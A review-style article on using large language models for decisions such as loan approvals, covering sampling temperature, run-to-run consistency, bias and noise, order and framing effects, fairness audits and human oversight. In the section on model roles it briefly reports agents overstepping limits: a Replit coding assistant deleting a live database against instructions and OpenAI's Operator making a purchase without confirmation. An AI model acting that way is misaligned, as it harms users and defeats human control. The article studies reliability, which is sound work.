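# Large Language Models as Decision Makers: Reliability, Bias and Human Oversight

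## What it means for a language model to make a decision

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers built them to handle language, and researchers and firms now also use them to choose which diagnosis fits a scan, which applicant to interview, or whether to approve a loan. A decision in this sense means selecting one option from several, whether a person reads the output as advice or software carries it out.

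*Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) applies to language models Herbert Simon's older division of decision making into three phases: intelligence (recognising the problem and gathering information), design (setting criteria and listing alternatives) and choice. Models can assist with all three, and a poor summary in the first phase can determine the outcome before anyone chooses. Choice is the easiest phase to test because an experimenter can count approvals and refusals.

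### From prompt to choice

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, uses fictional mortgage applications to test Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model whose parameters anyone can download. The prompt instructs the model to act as an expert mortgage underwriter and answer with one letter, A to approve or B to deny. It lists the applicant's name, credit score band, income and county, the sum requested, and the loan as a share of the property's value.

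The model splits this prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), passes them through 48 layers of arithmetic, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a likelier next token. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B, so the decision came down to two numbers. If A leads B by *d* points, then

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. With a lead of one point and a temperature of 1, the probability of approval is 73%. Halving the temperature raises it to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher score wins every time.

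In ordinary use, the software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, our applicant would get about 73 approvals and 27 refusals from 100 identical submissions. Tripathy and Buckmann instead took the option with the higher score. Even that does not guarantee the same answer on every run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in floating-point arithmetic among the known sources of variation.

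The scores come from two rounds of training. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text of all kinds. Post-training then adjusts it with examples of instructions and good responses, and often with human ratings of its answers. Tripathy and Buckmann mention, without giving figures, that the pre-trained version of Gemma approved every application regardless of credit risk. The token A always scored higher than B, probably because A appears more often in the training text. The post-trained version approved applications more often as credit scores rose.

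A model can also write out reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so the reasoning shifts the final scores for A and B. *AgentFairBench* (2026) isolates this step with a loan prompt in which only the closing instruction varies: decide directly, reason step by step first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or optionally request one more piece of information. A fifth instruction is as long as the step-by-step one but doesn't ask for reasoning, because the extra words alone might change the answer.

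A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what caused its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a man requests a $73,937 loan to pay for a holiday. When the request is worded casually, the model rejects it and cites the holiday as a red flag. When the request is worded formally, the model approves it on the grounds that his finances outweigh the same concern. The formal version also mentions his family, so the two requests differ in more than tone. In a larger test on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fluent English raised approvals by 3.5 percentage points over error-filled English, but the reasoning mentioned language quality only about 1% of the time.

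What happens to the letter A afterwards depends on the system around the model. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which one model reads the application and a fixed guidebook and determines the outcome alone, with no check that the file is complete. According to Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, other firms have begun to use mortgage agents alongside human loan officers, although the best commercial models reached an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of only 80.8% on the benchmark's loan-origination questions.

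### The roles a model can have

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions that people make with language models and derives 17 roles for the model. In many of them, the model acts as an adviser. It may offer a second opinion, argue the opposite case, explain another program's prediction, or guide a person through the steps without giving the answer. Some systems use the model to rank films or products by a user's tastes, and others use it to grade outputs, often those of other models. It can also replace a conventional prediction algorithm, and developers now offer typed decision models for this purpose. *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one that returns a probability for each option in a fixed list.

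The review's 17 roles don't include agents that act without a person, the case with the most at stake. An agent uses tools to edit files, send messages and spend money. Rabanser and colleagues note that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Because an agent makes many small decisions to reach one result, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole sequence of actions.

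The role a prompt gives a model can change its answer to the same case. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 100 radiology reports, half of them from patients with a blood clot in the lung. They had removed the easy reports that named the condition. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95% depending on the role and the accompanying information. Both extremes came from the judge role, where one prompt stated that another AI system had found a clot and the other stated that it had found none. When the prompt asked for a second opinion and stated a doctor's view, the model agreed with the doctor on six reports whichever view the doctor was said to hold. Six reports from one model is a small result, but a patient with a clot would lose the independent check that a second opinion is meant to provide.

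### Who can stop the decision

Human oversight usually takes one of two forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs every approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, as when loan approvals go out automatically but an officer can halt them. Writers on autonomous weapons make the same distinction between weapons that a person must trigger and weapons that attack by themselves unless a person stops them.

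Research on language models uses the term "human-in-the-loop" more loosely. Chappidi and colleagues applied it to any study whose designers meant a person to review or interact with the output, which is a far weaker condition than requiring a person's signature. Even a required signature proves little if the person signing is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against one's own evidence. Human-on-the-loop supervision takes less time per case but offers little protection when the action is irreversible.

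### Standards for a good decision

Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the right answer, is the obvious standard but often the hardest to apply. A lender learns only years later whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that accuracy does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. This difference matters to a bank because it can route likely failures to staff only if it can predict them.

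Consistency over time means giving the same case the same answer a week later. Rabanser and colleagues run a task repeatedly, take the share *p* of successful runs, and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Invariance requires that a choice stay the same when only the wording or order of the question changes. Rabanser and colleagues measure a version of it by dividing accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals. But if rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, this ratio stays at 1 even though twenty decisions have changed. A strict test therefore has to compare answers case by case.

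Comparing a model's answers to equivalent questions can reveal a failure of invariance even when people disagree about the right decision. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to give a hospital's last bed to a certain patient, and "no" again when asked whether to withhold it from that patient. These answers contradict each other, whichever decision is right. Chappidi and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which models leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so their recommendations depended on whether the question described an action or an omission.

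A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that 80% of the applicants it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. Calibration alone is not enough for choosing between people. If 80% of all applicants repay and the model gives every applicant an 80% chance, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help a lender choose between them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

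Equal treatment means that changing only a person's group does not change the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this with 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The model reached different decisions within 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, a difference well within chance.

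No single standard can replace the others. A model that refuses every loan applicant is consistent, invariant and even-handed, but useless to a lender. Progress on one standard also does not guarantee progress on the others. Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They score the severity of harm separately because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

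### Bias and noise

Errors come in two kinds. Bias is systematic error, which pushes answers in the same direction each time; social bias is the case where the push depends on who the applicant is. Noise is unwanted variation between answers to the same case. For numerical answers the two add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from that average. The formula holds because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross-term is zero.

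Suppose the right size for a loan is $200,000, and two decision makers each see the application twice.

| | First answer | Second answer | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker A | 208 | 212 | 210 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| Decision maker B | 192 | 212 | 202 | 4 | 100 | 104 |

A and B have the same total error but need different remedies. Averaging ten independent answers divides the variance by ten, which reduces B's error to 14 but leaves A's at 100.4. A needs a correction of $10,000, and repeating the question will not reveal this to someone who does not know the right figure.

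Yes-or-no decisions behave similarly. If approval is correct and a model approves in 70% of runs, its error rate of 0.30 is the sum of its squared bias (0.09) and its variance (0.21), and a majority vote over many runs would nearly always be right. If it approves in only 30% of runs, the vote would raise the error rate from 0.70 to nearly 1.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of several 2025 models into bias and variance, taking at least 30 samples for most questions. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to hard science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging rarely suits agents, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and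 averaged.

### What each kind of study can establish

The model that passed Tripathy and Buckmann's name test was not fair under every prompt, so the test result holds only for the conditions tested. An automated search produced instructions that never mentioned race but told the model to treat an applicant's name and region as signs of credibility. Under those instructions, the model approved 37.6% of applications with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Tripathy and Buckmann also altered the model's internal state directly by adding a magnified copy of the average difference in that state between the two groups. This turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White names into refusals. No lender would do this in normal business, but the result shows that information about race was still inside the model and could affect its decisions.

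Other methods have limits of their own.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or reordered questions | How often answers change when nothing relevant has changed | Which answer is right |
| Experiments from the psychology of judgement | Whether a particular irrelevant cue moves the answer, and how far | Whether the mechanism resembles the human one |
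| Economic and strategic experiments | Whether choices fit together, and how they respond to prices, odds or opponents | Conduct when the money or weapons are real |
| Paired audits | Whether a change of name, group or manner of speech alone alters the outcome | Equal treatment under prompts outside the audit |
| Calibration tests | Whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies | Whether they will match for a different population |
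| Comparisons with professionals | Who does better on the same prepared cases | Results where someone must first gather the facts |
| Experiments on human reviewers | Whether people catch the model's errors under set conditions | Vigilance after months of routine |
| Records from organisations | What happened in actual use | What would have happened without the model |

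## Tests that repeat or reorder the same question

An experimenter can test a decision maker's consistency without knowing the right answer. The simplest test is to submit the same case many times and count how often the answer changes. The experimenter then changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of the prompt or the order of the options, and counts again.

Plain repetition has to come first because it gives the baseline. If a model changes its answer in 10% of cases when the same question is repeated word for word, a 10% change after reordering the options is no evidence of an order effect.

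### Counting changed answers

The agreement rate is the share of paired runs that give the same answer, and the flip rate is the share that don't. Researchers who test agents often use pass^k, a stricter measure that requires success on every one of *k* runs. A more lenient measure, pass@k, requires at least one success in *k* runs.

These measures can distinguish between models that have the same accuracy. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and both are right 80% of the time. The first has an 80% chance of being right on each question, and its errors are independent from run to run. The second is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

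| | Errors vary from run to run | Errors repeat on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Two runs agree | 68% | 100% |
| Right at least once in three runs (pass@3) | 99.2% | 80% |
| Right on all three runs (pass^3) | 51.2% | 80% |

Two runs of the first model agree 68% of the time (both right 64%, both wrong 4%). The second model never changes its answer, so it would score perfectly on a test that measured only agreement, even though it gets a fifth of its cases wrong.

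The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2p − 1)², is the flip rate on a different scale. It equals one minus twice the chance that two independent runs disagree, so the first model scores 0.36. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, their original formula gave zero to any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

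### Identical requests, different answers

Some variation comes from random sampling, which the temperature setting controls. The flip rate from sampling depends on how far one option leads the other. At a temperature of 1, two runs disagree 39% of the time when the lead is one point and about 1% of the time when it is five. Sampling therefore matters most for borderline applicants, and a test that uses only easy cases will miss its effect.

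Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of the remaining variation to how servers group requests.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which it rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model's scores come from very long sums, which a server computes for many users at once, in a batch. When the batch size changes, the software may divide the sums differently among the chip's processors, which changes the order of the additions and slightly changes the scores. Users can't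 see how busy the server is, so the change looks random to them.

Thinking Machines points out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same data and the same chip, gives exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given for why answers to a repeated question vary, which was that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

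To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses matched. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a job in a separate test on a smaller model.

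A rounding difference this small can change a token only when two candidates are almost equally likely. This can happen once in a single-letter answer but at any point in a thousand tokens of reasoning, and everything after the first divergence builds on different words. The wording can change without changing the decision, though. Both of Feynman's birthplaces are correct, so a lender can't use the 80 texts to estimate how often a loan decision would flip.

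### Repeated runs of agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured outcomes rather than wording. They gave 15 models 165 general questions that require browsing and handling files (from a benchmark called GAIA) and 26 airline customer-service requests (from τ-bench). They had discarded the other 24 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

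On Princeton University's tracker, agents' average outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.55 means that in about 28% of pairs of runs on the same task, one run succeeded and the other failed, compared with about 8% for a score of 0.87.

These consistency scores are misleading without the accuracy beside them. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the 2024 Anthropic model succeeded only 20.5% of the time on the airline tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, because it failed most tasks on every attempt. The agent with the lowest consistency score overall was right about half the time, which leaves the most room for results to vary. Consistency also depends on the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, reports 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, using a broader consistency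 score that also counts the path taken and the resources spent.

The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but to perform them in a different order. The order can matter as much as the outcome. An airline agent that issues a refund before checking the customer's identity has broken the rule, even though it took the right actions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. They also warn that testing at a temperature of zero may overstate how reliable agents are in ordinary use, where operators often choose a higher setting to get better answers.

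### Variation among people and among models

People are inconsistent too, so models should be compared with them. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared GPT-4o and two Claude models with people who had played the seller in a simulated auction. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100. The item sold if the highest bid reached the reserve, and the buyer paid the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever was higher. Each model played 40 sellers, each with a prompt containing the age, gender and background of a real person.

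The models earned an average of 33.0 to 34.5 per round, and the people earned 32.8. But the standard deviation of the reserve prices was 23 for the people and only 8 to 12 for the models. Repeating the experiment or varying the temperature between 0 and 1 gave almost the same sequences of prices.

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of this work for businesses, concludes that models often match human accuracy without reproducing human noise. The auction is better evidence for the difference in noise than for the match in accuracy, because competition between bidders usually sets the final price, so a seller can choose a poor reserve price and lose little. Part of the spread in human reserve prices probably reflects bias rather than noise, since people tend to set higher reserves when there are more bidders, which Feng and colleagues describe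 as a departure from the optimal strategy.

The models in the auction were steady while the agents in the Princeton study were erratic, and much of the difference comes from their tasks. Setting a reserve price means choosing one number. An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake changes every step that follows.

Models that each answer consistently can also differ widely from one another. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, reports on a University of Georgia study that asked seven chatbots three financial questions. All seven recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year, but they disagreed about how much a 30-year-old parent of two earning $100,000 should hold in emergency savings. Claude recommended $37,500, about $10,000 more than the average of the others. The researchers thought the advice broadly sound, but a customer's savings target would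 depend on which chatbot she used.

Some of the chatbots also changed their recommendations when the customer's stated race or gender changed. But Peat does not describe running the same prompt more than once, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to race or gender and how much would have appeared anyway.

### Changes of wording and format

A model that gives the same answer each time it sees a prompt may still give a different one when the prompt changes slightly. Nanyang Technological University reports that models often react more sharply than people do to small changes in a scenario.

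To test how rewording affects AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task's instructions. According to Princeton University's tracker, each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks was between 76% and 96% of its accuracy on the originals. In a separate test, the researchers made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and eight of the 15 agents lost no measurable accuracy. The researchers call it counterintuitive that agents handled tool failures better than reworded instructions.

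The effect of format is clearest in opinion questions, where no correct answer constrains the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international surveys. They reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the populations of the 15 countries compared. A researcher who used only one format could therefore have mistaken an effect of format for a cultural leaning.

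The second experiment was closer to a real decision. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which they preferred. They tested six such contrasts, with 100 pairs for each. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly altered the ratings on five of the six contrasts. Results shifted on three contrasts when the models rated each letter separately instead of comparing the two, on three when they had to give reasons first, and on three when they were told they were a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

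Some of these changes are less trivial than the paper implies. A career coach and a hiring manager may reasonably want different things from a letter, and reasoning before answering is meant to affect the answer. It is harder to justify a judgment that changes with the number of points on the rating scale.

The same paper re-examines a claim by Mazeika and colleagues, who made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons for 11 countries with a simpler scoring method. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a midpoint. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the format and do not reveal a stable preference.

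A neutral answer may instead reflect training to avoid sensitive comparisons. The four-point version may be the more relevant test for anyone who deploys a model to make forced choices, such as which patient gets the only hospital bed, because those choices have no midpoint.

### Why the order of options matters

The way a language model reads partly explains order effects. Its main operation, attention, lets it draw on other tokens as it processes each one, but in most language models causal masking restricts this to earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt describes Candidate 1, who has five years' experience, and then Candidate 2, who has seven. The model can draw on the first description when it processes the second, so its internal representation of Candidate 2 can include the fact that seven is more than five. Its representation of Candidate 1 cannot include this comparison, because the second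 description comes later. The final token, where the model makes its choice, can draw on both descriptions, but swapping the candidates still changes which one the model processes with a comparison available.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) says that causal masking causes order bias whatever the training data. It also blames patterns in human writing and the biases of the people who rate models' answers. Masking explains why order can matter, but not whether the first or the last option gains. Labels can also bias the choice. The pre-trained Gemma model in the mortgage study always favoured the letter A, so a careful test moves the letters and the contents separately.

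Position bias has received most attention in models that judge other models' outputs, typically by reading two answers to a question and picking the better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) showed judges the same pair of answers in both orders. The judges frequently favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4, the most consistent of them, gave the same verdict both ways in only about two-thirds of cases. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor estimate for current judges, but anyone who relies on a judge can easily repeat the test. The same check can be used when a model chooses from a list of job applicants or products.

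### What voting can fix

The obvious remedy for run-to-run variation is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three runs are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

With five runs, accuracy rises to 94.2%. For the model in the earlier table whose errors repeat on every run, accuracy stays at 80% however many runs vote, because they all give the same answer.

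Real models probably fall somewhere between. Suppose a model is always wrong on 10% of cases and right eight times in nine on the others, which again makes 80% overall. Taking the majority of three answers raises accuracy to 86.9%, and no number of votes can raise it above 90%. An operator can look for this limit by running a sample of cases with known answers many times and counting those the model gets wrong on every run.

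Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that agents on office tasks tend to repeat the same wrong answer when they retry, and that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way. This is weak evidence because Toloka sells data for training and testing models. But if the second finding holds, a vote among different companies' models would not remove these errors either.

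### What order-swapping can fix

Repeating a comparison in the same order and taking a majority vote does not reduce position bias, because the same position is favoured every time. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels the bias. Suppose an answer leads by *q* on its merits, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of *b*. The answer then leads by q + b when it comes first and by q − b when it comes second, which averages to *q*. With q = 0.5 and b = 1, the better answer wins by 1.5 when it comes first and loses by 0.5 when it comes second, for an average lead of 0.5.

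When the verdict changes with the order of the answers, an operator who can see the scores can average them across both orders and pick the better answer. An operator who sees only the contradictory verdicts can't do this. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and treating contradictory verdicts as ties. Ties are acceptable on a leaderboard, but a lender or a hospital still needs a decision, so someone has to settle them by another method.

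The bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same in both orders, and it may differ if it depends on what the answers contain. The method also requires many more runs for longer lists, because two options have only two orders but five have 120. Rotating a list of five through its five starting points puts every option in every position once, though it leaves most options with the same neighbours.

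Swapping the order of two answers also does not reveal bias toward features of the answers themselves, such as length, because a judge that prefers the longer answer in both positions passes the test. When Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers without adding information, judges such as Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version more than 90% of the time.

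## Experiments taken from the psychology of human judgement

Reordering or reformatting a question shows whether a model's answer changes, but usually gives no reason to expect a change in a particular direction. Over some fifty years, psychologists have identified irrelevant details that shift people's judgements in predictable directions. By adding the same details to a prompt, experimenters can test a model for bias as well as noise, and compare it with people who faced the same question.

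### Turning a human experiment into a model test

The best-known example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

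The gamble saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), so the two programmes have the same expected result in both versions. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, compared with only 22% of the second. This is a framing effect, in which people choose differently because the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses.

To run this experiment on a language model, an experimenter can paste each version into a separate conversation and ask for a one-letter answer. Tversky and Kahneman needed two groups of people, because someone who has read one version remembers it when reading the other, so they could compare only group averages. A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the operator stores it, so the experimenter can give both versions to the same model and count how often its answer changes. The experimenter still needs to repeat the runs and swap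 the options.

The story should change too, because the disease problem appears in many textbooks and a model may have learned the usual answer along with the question. A researcher could pose the same choice with an unfamiliar story in which a frost threatens 900 fruit trees, and one treatment saves 300 for certain while another has a one-third chance of saving them all.

Writing two equivalent versions of a question is harder than it looks. "Saves 200 people" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean "at least 200". A model that answers the two versions differently for this reason has not made a mistake.

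Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of experiment in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They generated 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. Each test has a control version and a treatment version that adds the biasing detail, and the difference between the two answers measures the bias.

### The first experiments

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, problems in decision making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. It could solve difficult problems presented as short stories, but its answers depended heavily on how the story was told, and it completely failed a causal reasoning task. According to *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 shared the human distance effect (people compare two numbers more easily when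 the numbers are far apart) but showed no anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later numerical judgement towards it.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models on problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to work out when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

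| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly misinterpreted the question and gave wrong answers other than the one it was designed to prompt. Larger models gave that wrong answer more often than people did, but the ChatGPT models largely avoided it. Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement, since ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation.

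Anchoring did not disappear in the same way. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, reports that Suri and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people and found that estimates shifted between low and high anchors. An anchored question requires the model to guess a quantity rather than solve a problem, so better arithmetic may help little. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* compared seven models from this period on tasks by Kahneman, Tversky and others, and found that they differed widely from one another.

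### Gains and losses in high-stakes advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on framing. In one of its prompts, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's start-up. The prompt gives either a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome (the gain version) or a 40% chance that it will not (the loss version). The model has to answer yes, no or uncertain, and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

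The benchmark has 60 scenarios in each of four fields: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each scenario appears with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), for a total of 240 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 prompts. The researchers sent each prompt to seven models in a separate query at temperature zero.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 complete groups, where a group is one scenario at one probability put to one model. In 98.1% of these changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Direct reversals between yes and no occurred in only 0.63% of groups. A user would therefore rarely get opposite advice from the two wordings, but would often get a firm answer to one and "uncertain" to the other.

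Most of the changes were in the same direction. When the wording changed from gain to loss, the answer went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 groups and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. These make up 92% of all changes, so the changes reflect bias and not just noise.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct yes-no reversal | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
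| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, raises the overall figure considerably. The other six models average 27%. The measure also favours models that hedge, because a model that answered "uncertain" to everything would never change its recommendation.

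The loss wording raised the risk score most when success was unlikely, by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 at 80%. Three people who did not know which wording had produced which answer also rated 140 pairs of answers. They judged that the action looked riskier in the answers to the loss wording (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale), so the tone of the advice had changed as well as the scores.

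Zhang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary variation between runs could explain the result. They rewrote 32 scenarios in conversational language and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. The recommendation differed in 7.1% of comparisons between runs with the same wording and in 34.3% of comparisons between gain and loss wording.

Far larger framing effects exist, but the wordings that produce them are less closely matched. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote by every living human. In one version, anyone who chooses option A survives, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of voters choose B. In a second version, if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the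 second.

The first version states explicitly that option A is safe, while the second leaves the reader to infer it. Wang and Zhang treat the two as logically equivalent, and on a careful reading they nearly are, but some of the 64-point difference may come from models that missed the inference, which would be a failure of comprehension. The investment prompts leave less room for this, because a 60% chance of success plainly implies a 40% chance of no success.

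### Rewriting the prompt or warning the model

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same three models and 32 scenarios. One restated the probability in a standard form that gives both sides: the probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome is 60%, and the probability that it will not is 40%. Changes of recommendation fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because putting both probabilities in the standard form makes the gain and loss prompts identical. The only disagreement left is the kind that comes from running one prompt twice. The remedy removes the cue from the prompt but does not make the model less sensitive to it. It may still be the most practical option for a bank or hospital that controls its own prompts. When customers write their own messages, the operator would need software that finds every probability and restates it correctly.

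The other remedy kept the original wording but told the model to work out both probabilities first and ignore how the outcome was phrased. Changes fell only to 22.8%.

Warning a model about bias can also make its judgements worse. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini and two open models. The prompts reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, improving a measure of independence from position by 40.5%. But on judgement problems such as anchoring and sunk costs, accuracy, measured as agreement with the model's own answer when the biasing detail was left out, fell by 4.4%.

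Huang and colleagues then found a direction in the internal state of each of the two open models that was associated with a bias, and subtracted it during the computation, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did with race in the mortgage study. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But when the researchers targeted judgement biases, the scores of one of the models, Qwen, fell by up to 19 percentage points on other tests. Customers of closed models cannot use this method because they have no access to the internal state.

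### Anchors and sunk costs

In Tversky and Kahneman's classic anchoring experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates.

Valencia-Clavijo adapted this for six small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. He did not sample one answer at a time. He calculated the probability that the model gave to each answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average:

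average estimate = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

The anchoring effect is the model's average answer after the high number minus its average answer after the low one. This measure can detect a shift too small to change the model's most likely answer. Most shifts were toward the anchor, but their size varied greatly between models. These models are old and weak by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to the models firms now use.

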